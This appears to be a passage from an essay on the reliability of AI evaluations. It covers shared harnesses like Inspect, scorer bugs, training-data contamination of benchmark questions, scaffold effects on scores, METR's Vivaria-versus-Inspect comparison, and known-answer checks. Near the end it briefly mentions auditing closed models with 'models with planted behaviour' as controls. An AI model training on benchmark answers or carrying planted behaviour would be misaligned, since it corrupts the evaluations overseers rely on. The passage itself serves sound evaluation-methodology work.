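If a developer and an outside evaluator run the same version of the same test in Inspect, they can compare their scores directly. If the scores differ, they can rule out many causes. Someone is also more likely to notice a bug because many people read and use the code. Apollo's engineers said Inspect had features that would have taken them months to build, and a small organisation can spend those months designing better tests.

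Agreement between the two is less informative, though, because a faulty scorer will give both of them the same wrong number. The same holds for two government institutes that run the same test from Inspect Evals. As with fMRI packages that share an assumption, there are fewer independent checks than organisations. People found most of the errors above when a score disagreed with a result from outside the harness. A user compared ROUGE-L scores with published results, and leaderboard users compared MMLU scores with those in Meta's paper. Neither comparison would have revealed an error if everyone had used the same code from the start.

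Developers can also prepare for a test they know. After a year, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reported that some newer models showed signs of having been trained on the leaderboard's questions. This is a stronger reason to keep questions private than to keep software private. The CORE-Bench team had held back a second set of papers for this reason, and planned to use it once an agent passed 80%. But outsiders can't check private questions for grading errors.

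A harder problem is that a standard scaffold can favor some models over others. The Princeton team used one scaffold for every model to make the comparison fair. But Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, while the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better with the standard scaffold. The team suspects that developers now train models to work with their own scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The paper notes that researchers often treat gains of 2 to 4 points as real progress. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should probably test it with both the developer's scaffold and a neutral one, and report both results.

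### The cost of independent checks

The most thorough check is a second implementation. METR had one for a while, because it built its own framework, Vivaria, in 2023 before moving to Inspect. It ran the same tasks in both and estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
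|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

All the new figures lie within METR's margins of error, but those margins mostly allow for a different choice of tasks, and here the tasks were the same. A task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. On a newer set of tasks, three models got nearly identical results in the two frameworks. The results for o3 were 116 and 119 minutes. Overall, the move had only a modest effect. METR could show this because it had kept Vivaria running, and it will lose that check if it stops maintaining it.

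A second harness also can't reveal a mistake made after scoring. In March 2026, METR explained an error it had recently fixed in the statistical model that turns scores into time horizons. Running the tasks in another harness would have fed different scores into the same faulty calculation.

Evaluators can get much of the benefit by writing only a second scorer and applying it to saved answers, which avoids paying for more model runs. The formula for comparing two models applies here too. If the original scorer misjudges 1% of answers, evaluators who independently mark 300 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one it got wrong. Marking by hand is slow for long agent tasks, but the Princeton team used it to confirm that its grader had rejected correct work.

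Known-answer tests take even less work. An evaluator gives the scorer made-up answers whose correct marks she already knows. A perfect set should get 100%, an empty one 0%, and random letters about 25% on a test with four options. "I would choose B" should count as B, and a script that crashes should count as a failure. These cases would have exposed the letter-search mistake and the harness that recorded failures as successes. Zhao and colleagues recommend running such checks whenever someone adds a new measure. However, the checks catch only problems that somebody thought of. The CORE-Bench team had checked every task by hand but did not expect a zero-width interval.

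Published logs let outsiders find problems nobody anticipated. Their main drawback is that they reveal the questions, so later models may learn the answers in training. The Princeton team encrypts the records it publishes and includes decryption instructions on *CORE-Bench Hard*, presumably to keep the text out of training data. For tests of hacking or biological weapons, the answers themselves may be dangerous. An evaluator could share those logs only with other evaluators and publish a hash of the files to prove later that they are unaltered.

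For routine comparisons, one shared harness with known-answer tests is probably a sensible choice. When a result could decide whether a company releases a model, the extra work of adding a second scorer and marking some results by hand is small compared with the harm of a wrong decision. An outside evaluator has fewer options when studying a closed model's internals. She can't write a second implementation without the weights and the code, and she may not be allowed to publish the activations. She would have to rely more on known-answer tests, including random-weight controls and models with planted behaviour, and the company would have to agree to run them through the same service as its own model.
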